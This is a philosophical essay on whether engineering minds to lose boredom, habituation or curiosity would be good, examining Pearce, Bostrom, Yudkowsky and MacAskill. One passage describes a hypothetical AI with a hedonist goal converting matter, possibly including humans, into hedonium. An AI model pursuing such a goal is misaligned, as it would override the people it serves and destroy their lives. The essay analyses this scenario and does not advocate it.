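# Removing boredom or keeping the drive for novelty in redesigned minds

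## What it would mean to adjust boredom and the taste for novelty

Boredom is an unpleasant state in which someone wants to be engaged but can find nothing that engages them. People have always dealt with it by changing their circumstances, such as their job, what they are watching or the people they are with. If they learn to redesign minds with drugs, genetic changes, implants or software, they could also choose how easily a being gets bored and how strongly it wants new things. Philosophers and writers on the long-run future disagree about what to choose. Some expect that removing boredom would free people to enjoy the best life they can reach for as long as they like, while others expect it to destroy most of what makes a future worth having.

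"Removing boredom" can mean several different changes to a mind, and a person might welcome one and dread another.

### The terms

Felt boredom is the unpleasant state itself. *The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2012) compared psychodynamic, existential, arousal-based and cognitive theories of boredom and found a common core: "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". It describes a bored person as failing to hold attention on the thoughts or surroundings that a satisfying activity would need, dwelling on that failure, and blaming the environment for it. In a doctor's waiting room, for example, the magazines are uninteresting and, as the Association for Psychological Science's *I'm Bored!* describes it, the clock's second hand moves so slowly that you feel sure it is broken. Psychologists also distinguish this passing state from a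 lasting tendency to get bored easily, as *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* does, and a redesigner could work on either.

Dullness is a property of an activity or a life that offers little of interest, whether or not anyone feels bored by it. Someone daydreaming in a waiting room is not bored, as Cheryl Fok (2026) points out in *Boredom*, yet the room offers the daydreamer no more than it offers someone watching the clock. Fok doubts that "boring" names an objective feature of things. Crochet is extremely repetitive, and Fok is rarely bored by it, while a traveller can be bored on a holiday they have looked forward to for weeks. But if dullness is real, editing the feeling of boredom does not make a dull activity or life any less dull.

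Habituation is the weakening of a response, including pleasure, to a repeated stimulus. People who walk into a bakery soon stop noticing the smell. The philosopher August Gorman gives a case closer to boredom in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*. If you watch your favourite film five times in a row, by the fifth showing you no longer seem to care about it, though neither the film nor your ability to appreciate it has changed. After a few months' break, you may enjoy it again.

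The novelty drive is the desire for new experiences, activities or insights. Someone who takes an unfamiliar road home, with no complaint about the usual one, is acting on it. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, argue that this drive and boredom are distinct. They compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. Boredom pushes a person out of surroundings that yield little information, much as hunger signals a lack of food, while curiosity pulls the person towards a particular source of information. A patient in a waiting room who follows a headline into a magazine might be acting from either motive, and an onlooker could not tell which. Seiler and Dan think that nobody feels both at once, since curiosity is pleasant and boredom is unpleasant. As lasting traits, however, the two can occur together or separately. Questionnaire studies have found correlations between them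 ranging from about −0.3 to +0.5. These studies rely on self-report, but their results fit badly with the idea that boredom and curiosity are opposite ends of a single scale.

Felt novelty is the sense that something is new. It can occur when nothing new is present, as when someone rereads a detective story after forgetting who the murderer was.

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly in the mind, bypassing the things that normally cause it. The word comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. HedWeb's *Happiness Becomes You* describes such rats pressing a lever to stimulate themselves for days, choosing this over food, sleep and sex. The closest everyday equivalent is a drug that lifts someone's mood when nothing good has happened.

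Boredom and the taste for novelty occur together in people today, but the debate starts from the premise that a mature enough technology could adjust each separately. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world that has solved its practical problems and supposes that human nature has by then become "entirely malleable". In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he mentions direct manipulation of the brain as one means to pleasure in such a world. The online essay *Utopic Nightmares* argues that a human mind amounts to signals, subroutines and memory storage, so people with enough technical skill could alter even its evolved parts, perhaps through genetic modification or by moving to digital minds. They could then edit out boredom altogether or gain direct control over when and how they feel it. For a digital mind, this is fairly easy to picture as a change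 to a few parameters in a program. Whether a brain's functions can be separated as neatly is an empirical question, and the premise assumes that they can.

### Five edits and one afternoon

Suppose a machine lets a woman relive a perfect afternoon in every detail, as often as she likes. She swam in a lake with two old friends, ate a long lunch with them in the shade, and walked back with them as it got dark. She remembers the earlier rounds, and at the end of each one she can repeat the afternoon or leave. If her mind is left as it is, she finds the second afternoon lovely and the fifth a little flat. By about the tenth, she knows every joke before it comes, wishes she were elsewhere, and leaves.

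Suppose first that she loses only the ache of boredom. The jokes still go stale, because she still habituates, and her attention still drifts off the conversation. Her pleasure fades towards nothing, but no discomfort follows. She wants new things as much as ever, so in Seiler and Dan's terms she has lost the hunger and kept the appetite. While she stays, she picks up whatever she missed in the early rounds and then learns almost nothing. She leaves if something else in view attracts her, but if nothing does, she may go round the lake for a very long time, mildly indifferent.

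Removing habituation instead would make the ten-thousandth swim as good as the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* quotes a similar example from Bostrom, in which a reader might exhaust the interest of Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but the 162,330th cup of tea may be worth no less than one drunk a century earlier. The woman at the lake enjoys every round fully and wants the next one. She also wants other things, because her novelty drive is intact and she learns nothing more from the afternoon. So she probably repeats it many times until she gets curious about something else, and she will enjoy it just as much when she comes back.

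Gorman thinks that boredom depends on whether activities seem interesting and worthwhile, and that a supply of pleasant ones does not prevent it. If that is right, she might be bored even though her pleasure never fades. The rats in HedWeb's account of wireheading never developed a tolerance to their pleasure either, but her condition differs from theirs because her pleasure still comes from the lake, the food and her friends, which a wireheaded woman would not need.

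If she loses the desire for new things but keeps both the ache and the habituation, the result is nearly the reverse of losing the ache. By the tenth repetition, the afternoon has faded and no longer engages her, and she feels restless and wants to get away. But novelty in itself doesn't attract her, so she goes to an afternoon from another year that she already knows to be good, and when that one fades she moves to a third. By then the lake feels fresh again, as Gorman's film does after a few months, and she can start over. She keeps rotating through old favourites, with some discomfort at each change, and learns only by accident.

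To keep her at the lake for good, a designer would have to remove both her habituation and her desire for new things. There would then probably be no ache of boredom left to remove, because a person who is wholly satisfied with what she has and wants nothing else has little reason to feel it. Critics of abolishing boredom often have something like this combination in mind.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complex Novelty*, quotes a passage he finds "utterly horrifying" from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. It describes Peer, a digital person who has modified himself to love carving table legs. Peer has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Earlier he wrote over three hundred comic operas, contributed new results to group theory, and spent sixty-seven years on the workings of the brain. He changes pursuits because a supervising program,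 his "exoself", imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals, not because he grows restless. A mind could thus keep encountering new things without ever seeking them, as long as something outside its current wants kept moving it along.

Felt novelty without anything new would also keep the woman at the lake, and one of the two ways to supply it is to alter her memory. Gorman imagines a therapist who offers a pill that erases part of a patient's past, so that the patient can enjoy old pursuits afresh. With such a pill, every swim in the lake feels to the woman like her first. She is surprised and delighted, and believes she is getting the novelty she wants. By evening she forgets whatever she learned about her friends that afternoon, and later she learns it again. If offered the machine, she accepts for the same reasons as before. Gorman sees a problem whether or not she knows about the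 pill. If she knows what it does, she may find it all futile. If it also erases her knowledge of having taken it, the break in her mental life may be so deep that one can doubt whether the person who survives is still her.

The other way leaves her memory alone and adds the thrill directly. She knows what her friend is about to say, but it still feels new to her. She feels the excitement of discovery and doesn't sense that anything is missing, so she stays, although she learns nothing. This is wireheading limited to one feeling. In an exchange under *Utopic Nightmares*, one participant asks another whether they would accept a way to feel the same thrill and novelty directly if exciting truths ran out. The other says they would prefer death, and refuses for the same reason they would refuse a drug that made them infinitely happy forever.

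The last edit changes how much two things must differ to count as different. With a low enough threshold, an afternoon on which the wind ruffles the water slightly differently is a new afternoon. The machine must still vary the details, because an exact replay contains no differences to notice at any threshold. According to the *Book Review*, Bostrom considers something similar for people who have run through all possible art. Each time they run out, they could slightly change their standard of what is interesting and so distinguish ever finer gradations. Yudkowsky jokingly suggests a cruder version, in which Peer becomes stupid enough that carving a table leg is difficult again, and so poor at generalising that each leg is a new and exciting challenge.

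Which of these the woman gets matters a great deal. In Bostrom's version she becomes a connoisseur of light on water. She perceives more than she used to and really does learn, though about smaller and smaller matters. In Yudkowsky's version she cannot carry a lesson from one afternoon to the next, so she feels she is learning when she is only repeating old lessons. Either way she is interested, by her own standard gets the new things she wants, and goes round again. The threshold could also be set the other way, so coarsely that every afternoon at every lake counted as the same experience. She would then leave after the first round and soon run short of places to go.

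### The positions and the questions that divide them

Two positions favour removing boredom. Pearce (1995), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, set out a programme that would make felt boredom impossible while preserving curiosity. Minds would be steered by gradients of well-being, the differences between good feelings and better ones. *Utopic Nightmares* accepts a stable optimum, in which beings reach the best state they can and stay there without searching further.

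Two positions oppose removing boredom. Yudkowsky, who made the general case in *Value is Fragile* (2009), holds that novelty is a terminal value, something people want for its own sake, and that a future whose inhabitants had lost the drive for it would be worth almost nothing. The second position is that feeling bored is sometimes an accurate perception that a pursuit has nothing left to offer, so a mind that couldn't feel bored would miss something true about its own life.

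The two sides disagree about whether a mind without boredom would stop improving. Such a mind might keep using the best option it already knows (exploitation) and stop trying unknown options to learn their worth (exploration). Another question is whether anyone could remove boredom without also removing something else, such as curiosity. It also matters whether a very long life would use up what is interesting. If it would, even people who love novelty might have to choose between editing their minds and enduring tedium. Finally, the two sides disagree about whether to judge the change by the values a person holds before it or after it.

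## The case for making boredom impossible while keeping curiosity

David Pearce is a British philosopher who wants to end suffering in all sentient life, mainly by rewriting genes. He published this plan online as *The Hedonistic Imperative*. The plan covers boredom, though as a minor item compared with torture or despair. In a May 2025 interview for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary, Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian, someone who thinks that preventing suffering is all that matters ethically. He says that negative utilitarians want to eliminate "disappointment, boredom and even the faintest twinge of regret". They want to remove every experience below "hedonic zero", the point at which an experience feels neither good nor bad, and this includes felt boredom.

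Pearce doesn't ask his allies to share this ethics. His argument about boredom depends instead on a claim about biology and a proposal for what should replace boredom.

### Why Pearce thinks boredom can go

Pearce writes that boredom, like other states of mind, arose by chance, and that natural selection kept it because creatures that could get bored in the right circumstances passed on more of their genes. An animal that tired of a picked-over bush, for example, would go and look for another. Pearce thinks this history gives us no reason to be grateful for boredom, since sadness, anxiety and discontent are also often good for our genes but simply bad for us.

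Pearce thinks the immediate physical basis of boredom is the feedback that makes the brain tolerant of whatever keeps happening. The quick form of this feedback is habituation. In the slower form, genes adjust the receptors through which nerve cells respond to chemical signals. The same feedback drives the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people's mood to return to its usual level after good luck. Lottery winners and newly-weds discover this over and over, he says, and most people would be "periodically bored, depressed or angst-ridden" even in a recreated Garden of Eden.

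If boredom has a mechanism, biologists can learn to disable and replace it. Pearce's most encouraging example is iproniazid, a drug that doctors gave to veterans at an American tuberculosis sanatorium in the early 1950s. After a few weeks, many of them felt exceptionally happy. Most had not been depressed beforehand, and Pearce does not think relief at getting well explains the change. Unlike with most recreational drugs, their brains did not develop a tolerance to the effect. Pearce expects boredom to become neurophysiologically impossible within a few generations.

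The last step of the argument is that a being who can no longer feel bored has lost nothing of value. Pearce grants that discontent has been "the motor of progress", though he thinks most of it has been unproductive. He claims that any use boredom had came from the information it carried, and that a pleasant feeling could carry the same information.

The earlier steps are weaker than they look. Hunger also evolved to serve genes, and a person who lost it might starve, so boredom's evolutionary origin doesn't settle whether we would be better off without it. Tolerance also explains only some boredom. It explains why a favourite film grows dull by the fifth viewing, but a bad lecture can bore someone in its first five minutes, before tolerance has had time to develop. Disabling tolerance would keep the film enjoyable without making the lecture any less boring. To deal with the lecture, Pearce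 would have to lift the listener's overall mood so that even a bad hour felt good. The sanatorium story suggests that such a lift can last a while, although it leaves out how often the happy veterans got bored.

So the case rests mostly on the last step, and on whether something pleasant really could do boredom's job.

### "I'd get bored of being happy all the time"

Pearce has a critic raise this complaint and claim that nobody can be well without variety. He admits that the phrase "perpetual bliss" sounds tedious, and he cites George Bernard Shaw's remark that many writers have described a day by the sea, while no one has tried to describe heaven. But he thinks the critic has imagined a present-day brain in a future heaven. That brain would get bored. Pearce proposes changing the brain, and anyone who still pictures tedium has missed what removing the physical basis of boredom would mean.

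Pearce also blames our imaginations. Religious artists depicted the tortures of hell far more vividly than the delights of heaven, and people today can still invent endless disasters. Happiness may still come in as many kinds as misery, most of them so far unexplored.

In the reply, he also distinguishes happiness from the things people are happy about. Particular things, such as love affairs, do become boring, but he interprets the wireheading experiments with rats as showing that happiness itself never does. When one thing stops satisfying people, they can be happy about another.

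Déjà vu makes a new situation feel familiar, and the rarer jamais vu makes something familiar seem strange, as though the person were meeting it for the first time. Pearce concludes that the sense of newness doesn't depend on anything being new, so an engineer who understood that sense could attach it to any experience. He welcomes the prospect that the thrill someone might have felt at witnessing the Creation could become "a property of every second of one's life".

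Déjà vu shows that felt novelty and real novelty can be separated, at least for a moment. It is much less clear whether a mind could run for years with the two disconnected and still navigate its surroundings.

Pearce has in effect given the critic two answers. The first is that a happy future would contain an enormous variety of real things to discover. The second is that it wouldn't need to, because engineers could supply the feeling of discovery directly. The second won't reassure anyone who worries that they would stop learning. But Pearce clearly wants real discovery too. In the 2025 interview he looks forward to exploring billions of kinds of conscious experience that nobody can yet conceive of, and says that "the enterprise of knowledge has scarcely begun".

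Pearce also has a moral reason for keeping curiosity. If creatures elsewhere in the universe are suffering, rescuing them would take advanced technology, wide-ranging research and a very long time, and a species devoted to wireheading could not do it. Pearce calls wireheading a legitimate choice for an individual, but he doesn't advocate it as the future.

### Gradients of well-being

Pearce argues for a mind that runs entirely on differences between good feelings. His future person would move towards the sublime and away from the merely wonderful, much as people today move towards pleasure and away from pain. He wants feelings to keep varying with circumstances, because that variation is how they inform us. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), he writes that extreme happiness doesn't hinder learning, but uniform happiness does.

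He applied the idea to boredom in *Superhappiness*, a BLTC talk that defends superhappiness and works through ten objections to it. He suggests that boredom's future counterpart could do a similar job without being unpleasant, because it would only need to feel less interesting than "spellbound fascination".

Suppose human feelings now run from −10 to +10, and geneticists move the whole scale up by 15 points, so that it runs from +5 to +25. Suppose also that the woman who can relive her afternoon at the lake as often as she likes could instead go walking in hills she has never visited.

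| | Today's scale | Moved scale |
|---|---|---|
| First afternoon at the lake | +8 | +23 |
| Fifth afternoon | +4 | +19 |
| Sixth afternoon | +2 | +17 |
| Tenth afternoon | −3 | +12 |
| A walk in the hills | +3 | +18 |

On today's scale, the lake scores higher than the hills for five afternoons and lower on the sixth. The same happens on the moved scale, because adding 15 to everything leaves every difference unchanged. If she stayed for a tenth round anyway, she would feel better than anyone can feel now, and she would still have a reason to go to the hills. The online essay *Against Against Boredom* similarly treats the shift as a constant in the formula for how a mind feels, and infers that evolution has tended to favour a negative constant.

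The arithmetic works neatly only when she can see both options. On today's scale, the tenth afternoon drives her out even if she doesn't know about the hills, because it has become unpleasant and she wants to be anywhere else. At +12 it would not be unpleasant, so her mind would have to treat +12 as a poor score and send her looking for alternatives, as it does now at −3. A designer who raised her feelings would therefore also have to raise the point below which she starts to search, from 0 to +15. Pearce's scheme doesn't rule this out, but it is an extra piece of engineering, and without it she would be contented and might never find the hills.

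In the *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce imagines replacing our scale of −10 to +10 with one of +70 to +100, which is 50% wider and would allow sharper contrasts. He doesn't think the differences need to be large, though. He says that depressed people are the ones who tend to dither, while happy people are usually decisive and extremely happy people more so. This is his answer to the worry that someone choosing between two raptures would be paralysed, like the donkey in the medieval fable of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally attractive stacks of hay.

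Other critics ask how anyone could recognise happiness without sorrow to compare it with. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports Pearce's reply that some people are depressed all their lives, so he sees no reason why lifelong happiness should be impossible. Depressed people don't need good days to know that they are suffering. In an interview, Plausible Futures' *The Future of Sentience* (2021), he also describes Jo Cameron, a retired schoolteacher with two rare mutations, who never feels anxious, depressed or in pain. For decades she assumed that she was ordinary. Her case suggests that a person can live a recognisable life without much of what Pearce wants to abolish. He acknowledges that the evidence is imperfect because the mutations also impair her ability to detect bodily harm, the kind of loss his gradients are meant to avoid.

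Pearce gives two answers about how much else would change. According to BLTC, a person who prefers Beethoven to Brahms could keep that preference on the new scale and enjoy both more. In the 2025 interview, Pearce again says that a higher baseline wouldn't oblige anyone to change their values, relationships or preferences. But he then calls this "the homely story I tell a conservative audience". In practice, he expects the change to transform life beyond anything we can imagine. That may be wonderful, but it is hard to reconcile with the assurance that nothing we now value need be lost.

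### Getting stuck in paradise

If the engineers succeed in making everyone very happy, people might see little reason to keep improving a world that could be far better. In *Objections*, the manifesto's chapter of replies to critics, Pearce says that this worry "shouldn't be lightly dismissed" and gives three answers.

He first argues that natural selection has produced so many dreadful states of mind that the stuck world, even as a badly flawed paradise, would be ethically far preferable to ours. He also asks by whose standards it would be flawed, since its inhabitants would presumably have no complaints. This is a strong reason to prefer that world to the present one. But the critic asks whether we should risk settling for it when something better might be within reach, and the inhabitants' contentment might stop them from finding out.

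Pearce's next answer is that a society that renounced genetic engineering and relied on social reform could also get stuck in a rut, and he thinks most people today don't realise how trapped they already are. Drugs might even help, and he compares them to simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer makes some random jumps, including jumps to worse solutions, so that it doesn't settle on the first decent one it finds. LSD or ketamine might jolt a mind out of its rut in the same way, though he warns that the jolt can be violent and dangerous. By 2025 he was advising people to leave psychedelics alone until "we've sorted out our reward circuitry". On that timetable the jolts would come after the move to paradise, and people who were already happy would have to volunteer for them.

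To answer critics, Pearce proposes enhancing the brain's dopamine system, which he says would strengthen motivation and widen the range of activities a person finds rewarding. He notes that some tranquillisers that block dopamine, which he calls "rut-inducers", make people less motivated and less inclined to seek novelty. Enhancing dopamine, he says, would make a rut less likely, "though certainly not eliminated". He therefore thinks critics have the wrong kind of happiness in mind when they think of soma, the pacifying drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, or of the rat at its lever. Of his answers, this one bears most directly on curiosity, and it is his best if the neuroscience of dopamine supports it.

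It also depends on which kind of happiness people choose. Lifelong mystical serenity might appeal to anxious people in particular, and BLTC concedes that it could leave a whole civilisation "in perpetual stasis". Pearce therefore favours the energetic, exploratory kind, though he admits it has many pitfalls. The obvious one is mania, because a manic person has plenty of drive but loses critical judgement.

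After giving his three answers, Pearce writes in *Objections* that there is a sense in which getting stuck in paradise "is precisely what some of us are after". He even thinks that the distant future might hold constant bliss with no gradients at all. Stasis is therefore not quite a disaster for him, so his case depends less on the three answers. He prefers exploration for practical and moral reasons, most of which would no longer apply if suffering had ended everywhere.

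### If every moment is a revelation

Pearce's promise about novelty conflicts with his plan for gradients. Suppose every afternoon at the lake strikes the woman as a revelation, as fresh as the first. Then the lake stays at +23 for ever, the hills stay at +18, and she never goes to the hills. In the table, she went there because her pleasure in the lake faded, and Pearce wants to disable that fading to get rid of boredom. Her curiosity wouldn't send her there either, because the hills attracted her partly because they would feel new, and now the lake feels just as new.

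In an example from Pearce's talk, BLTC reports that electrically stimulating one region of the brain can make everything seem hilariously funny. Someone in that state can't tell a good joke from a bad one. Pearce would rather adjust how readily people are amused, so that they laugh more but still find some things funnier than others. He likewise expects people to find some things more beautiful than others, rather than feel a uniform "cosmic 'wow'" at everything. Novelty presumably needs the same approach, so that people are never bored but still find some things more interesting than others.

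If so, he has to give up the literal version of his promise. Each moment might seem breathtaking to us even though the woman found some much flatter than others. His recent statements suggest this view. In the *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, he writes that the aim is "not to abolish the hedonic treadmill" but to raise the level at which people live. On this reading she still habituates, and the tenth afternoon is a let-down by her own standards. She keeps nearly everything about boredom except the suffering. This proposal is coherent, and probably the one to hold him to, but it promises less than a life in which every second feels like the Creation.

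Another option is to let a machine do the comparing. Pearce observes that software can already make fine discriminations without feeling anything, so people might one day hand the job over and enjoy themselves without interruption. An implant could then alert the woman when she had learned all she could from the lake. She would have no obvious reason to act on the alert, since nothing in her own experience would support it. If the implant instead changed what she wanted, she would be like Egan's Peer, who meets new things without ever seeking them, and it would be odd to call her curious.

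Moving the scale leaves one more difficulty. *Itchy Feet*, an essay on the value of boredom, argues that boredom can make us drop a worthless project even when we can't see that it is worthless. Its example is Mr Casaubon in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, whose doomed scholarship bores his wife Dorothea and ought to have bored him. After a simple shift of 15 points, whatever boredom he could feel would still work, as a dip in pleasure. But Pearce also wants people to redesign their rewards to get the most intense pleasure from the activities they judge most worthwhile. BLTC mentions studying for sixteen hours a day. Casaubon judges his project worthwhile, so with his rewards arranged to match, he would love every hour of it, and no dip in pleasure would prompt him to drop it. He would need someone else, such as Dorothea, to tell him it was worthless. Pearce does at least predict that happier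 scholars will welcome criticism, since it will no longer feel like an attack.

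## The case for settling into a stable optimum

Pearce wants people to lose boredom but keep exploring. The online essay *Utopic Nightmares* defends a more drastic change, in which people reach the best state open to them and stay there. The woman at the lake would lose both her habituation and her desire for new things, and would never want to be anywhere else.

In reply to the familiar complaint that a perfect world or an endless life would bore everyone in it, the essayist questions whether people would still need new things. Most other replies promise an endless supply of them.

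### Why stop looking?

The essay and its author's replies to readers contain an argument in four steps:

1. People want new experiences because they would be bored without them.
2. A being that could not get bored would no longer have that reason to want them.
3. Searching also leads to discoveries that improve life, but each improvement adds less as life gets closer to the best it can be.
4. Eventually an hour spent searching costs more good than it is likely to find, so people should stop and enjoy what they have.

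As a first step, the essayist claims, "We value new experiences now because without that prospect we'd be bored". This is too strong as a claim about people today. If Seiler and Dan are right that curiosity is distinct from boredom, people would still seek new things out of curiosity after boredom had gone. So the essayist needs a second edit that removes curiosity, and has to show that nobody would lose anything of value by it.

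The case for settling would be stronger under a theory of motivation described by the Center for Reducing Suffering, on which people act mainly to relieve bothersome needs and desires, so no pleasure lies beyond perfect contentment. Some Epicureans also hold that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If either view is right, curiosity is just another bothersome desire, and a woman without it has nothing to gain from a second lake. But the essayist hopes for rapture, which on these views would be no better than contentment.

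The third and fourth steps don't depend on a theory of motivation. The essayist grants that boredom has been useful, especially to science. While people still suffer from hunger and disease, a restless researcher may do enormous good. In the world the essayist imagines, people have ended scarcity and illness and control their surroundings almost completely, so new discoveries matter much less. At some point technology's returns "stop compensating for a state less than perfect hedonism". After that, restlessness makes everyone a little less happy every day and achieves almost nothing.

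On the raised scale described earlier, an afternoon at the lake is worth 23 points and a walk in the hills 18, so the woman gives up 5 points each time she walks. That makes sense while the hills might lead her somewhere better, but not once she knows they won't. When she should stop depends on how long she would have to enjoy a discovery and how thoroughly she has already searched. Someone who has never left the lake doesn't know whether anywhere else is better, so the argument justifies stopping only after a thorough search.

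The essayist expects critics to say that control over our emotions would make life predictable and much less exciting. The essayist replies that, if so, people could edit that reaction too and enjoy life as much as before. The same reply works against any prediction that people in paradise would feel the lack of something. It would not persuade a critic who thinks the missing thing matters whether or not anyone misses it.

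### One best kind of person

The essayist then applies the same reasoning to the people who live in this world. Parents who could remove every defect from a child's body presumably should. If engineers can tell which tiny genetic differences give one child an advantage over another, it seems fair to give every child the ideal version. Upbringing also affects how well children do, so fairness seems to require the same perfect upbringing for all. But people differ because of their genes and upbringing, so once both are ideal, everyone has nearly the same body, personality, interests and skills. People already alive would probably alter themselves to match as their ideas of perfection converged.

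The essayist first reached this conclusion during a heated argument about *Brave New World* and admits to finding it horrifying. But a reasonably smart person from the past would also be horrified by our world, and might agree on reflection that life had improved. Yudkowsky makes this comparison in *Eutopia is Scary*, with Benjamin Franklin as the visitor. The essayist adds that people who could control nature and chose not to would be responsible for the happiness others lost as a result, which one could see as a great evil.

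Franklin's fright shows that a future can be both good and alarming, but not that this one is good, since he would presumably also be alarmed by changes for the worse. The fairness argument also falls short, because fairness might require only that every child have an equally good start, which two very different children could have. To get from fairness to identical people, the essayist has to assume that one combination of genes and upbringing is better than all the others. In the comments, the essayist defends this assumption by arguing that an exact tie for first place is unlikely, but concedes that if there were a tie, it would probably be among many options.

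### If pleasure is the only good

Hedonists can argue for a stable optimum more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines ethical hedonism as the view that only pleasure has value and only pain or displeasure has disvalue. On this view, new experiences are worth having only for the pleasure they bring, so it doesn't matter why people want them. If we also ought to produce as much value as we can, we should find whatever yields the most pleasure per unit of matter and energy and make as much of it as possible.

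The result is called hedonium, or orgasmium. EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the first term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence* how an AI with hedonism as its goal might make hedonium (a page of quotations, also called *Hedonium*, reproduces the passage). The AI would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure doesn't require, perhaps including memory, perception and language, and simulate little more than reward circuitry. It might look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

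Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) argues that a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, seems ethically committed to this conversion, including the conversion of human beings. It also suggests a compromise in which the conversion spreads outwards through space but spares a small island of minds. Qualia Computing calls this compromise inelegant in theory but effective in practice. The utilitarian would give up almost no happiness, since the island would be a negligible part of the whole.

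People can reject hedonism and still find it hard to avoid a uniform future. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who is developing a rival theory with Christian Tarsney in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), shows that two widely accepted principles are enough to favor uniformity. Pareto holds that an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. Anonymity holds that only the levels of well-being matter, not who has them. Suppose the best kind of life scores 100 and two other kinds score 99 and 98. In one world, three million people all live the best kind. In another, a million people live each kind. Anonymity lets us pair off the inhabitants of the two worlds in any order. In a million pairs the two people do equally well, and in the other two million the person in the uniform world does better, so by Pareto the uniform world is better. According to Forethought,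 average utilitarianism also favors uniformity, and so do even egalitarian theories, since a world of copies is perfectly equal.

MacAskill regards this as a problem for those theories. A defender of the stable optimum can take it as support.

For individuals, Bostrom treats permanent bliss as a fallback. If people in a solved world can think of nothing else to do, they can at least wirehead safely and live in bliss forever. According to the *Book Review*, he urges readers not to dismiss this option reflexively. This claim is much more modest than the hedonist's, because it makes bliss the worst outcome people could face.

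### Bliss that does not feel static

Pearce's enthusiasm for bliss started with wireheading. In an interview with What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?, he recalls learning in his mid-teens that animals don't become tolerant to stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, and concluding that everyone could be perpetually happy. He was disappointed that nobody else was keen. He decided that a more roundabout route was needed, one that kept minds sensitive to information, and this led him to gradients of bliss.

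In a later reply to critics, however, Pearce wonders whether gradients will last. He gives two practical reasons for keeping them. Fixing everyone at maximum bliss would lose the information that feelings carry, and uniformly happy beings would leave fewer descendants than their rivals. He thinks both reasons might eventually stop applying. Intelligent machines could take over every task that calls for discomfort or attention, and natural selection would stop once effectively immortal beings had filled every available niche. People able to set their own moods might then see no point in choosing anything less than the best. He asks whether, after running through the possibilities within their reach, they would "opt endlessly to replay mediocre games of chess" or keep to perfection.

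In Pearce's version people stop exploring because they have finished, whereas in *Utopic Nightmares* they may stop with much still unexplored because continuing isn't worth the trouble. Pearce's position is easier to accept, though it puts the end of the search very far off.

He also argues that constant bliss need not feel static. People who had mastered the chemistry of time perception could give each moment "rich internal dynamics" and make it seem to last an eternity. Their bliss could also be about something, as when they contemplate sublime beauty, elegant equations or hilariously funny jokes.

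It isn't clear what would be moving in such a moment. It could be like a long piece of music, which can be beautiful throughout and still develop. In that case only the level of pleasure would be constant, and the mind would still encounter new things. If the movement is only a feeling, Pearce's proposal offers the feeling of novelty without anything new. He doesn't choose between these readings, and says such speculations about the far future are perhaps "best avoided".

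### Whether the ten-thousandth afternoon counts

The case for settling depends on repeated experiences keeping their value. A woman's ten-thousandth afternoon at a lake might feel as good as her first and still add less to her life. If it adds much less, she would do better to go to the hills instead, even though she would enjoy them less.

Ben Bramble holds in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) that pleasures and pains fully determine how well a life goes. But he thinks purely repeated pleasures add nothing to it, because they bring nothing qualitatively new. On his view, a hedonist has no reason to keep the woman at the lake. Timmerman and Pereira challenge this view in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) by considering repeated pains. Suppose two people each have one lovely day and one dreadful day, and then one relives the lovely day forever while the other relives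 the dreadful one. If repeated pains also count for nothing, their lives are equally good, which is very hard to believe. If repeated pains do count, Bramble has to explain why pleasures are different.

The problem also arises between people. One participant in the discussion of *Utopic Nightmares* suggests that, on some computational theories of consciousness, two copies of a mind are morally no different from one. A universe full of identical happy people would then be worth no more than a single happy person. Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences. Even if he is wrong, the stable optimum would barely need to change. As MacAskill observes in his replies to critics of *The Saturation View*, changing the colour of a background object would make each copy count in full.

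MacAskill's own theory is a stronger objection to settling. He thinks a second copy of a blissful life is worth nearly as much as the first, but that further copies and near-copies add less and less, so that their total value never exceeds some limit. To support this, he asks readers to choose between a very long life of varied and wonderful experiences and their single best moment repeated over and over. He expects many to reject the repetition, even if they would never get bored.

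One commenter resists the theory. If someone told him that a clone had already had the same experience last week, he would insist that his own was good because he had felt it being good. Given a choice between two experiences and no memory of either, he would always take the more amazing one. This seems right about each experience on its own. But MacAskill is asking how good a life the experiences make together, and the commenter could enjoy every repetition and still have a poorer life than he might have had. A convinced hedonist would disagree with MacAskill on this point, so MacAskill's example will mostly persuade people who already doubt hedonism.

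### Passivity, variety and the loss of a life

Pearce's critics warn that people who were always elated would starve or neglect themselves, like rats that keep pressing a lever to stimulate their brains. This challenges the claim that searching eventually stops being worth the effort, since someone who stops paying attention may not notice a new danger. Pearce replies that whether pleasure incapacitates people depends on its kind, not its intensity, and that in a fully automated civilisation robots could look after even the incapacitated. A reader of *Utopic Nightmares* similarly worries that if people were identical, one disease might kill them all. The essayist accepts this as a reason not to try anything of the kind soon, but thinks an advanced AI could eventually handle any threat. Both replies rely on machines to explore on people's behalf. That may work, but people's survival would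 then depend on machines they were no longer curious enough to check.

Another reader doubts that the returns to growth ever run out. People reportedly say that about ten times their current income would be enough, whatever they earn, because they can't imagine how to spend more. Those who reach that income discover wants they didn't know they had. On this view, a final utopia is always the limit of somebody's imagination. The essayist answers that other beings might value experiences more the more often they repeated them. This shows that the desire for more is optional, but not that there is little left to find, which the third step of the argument requires.

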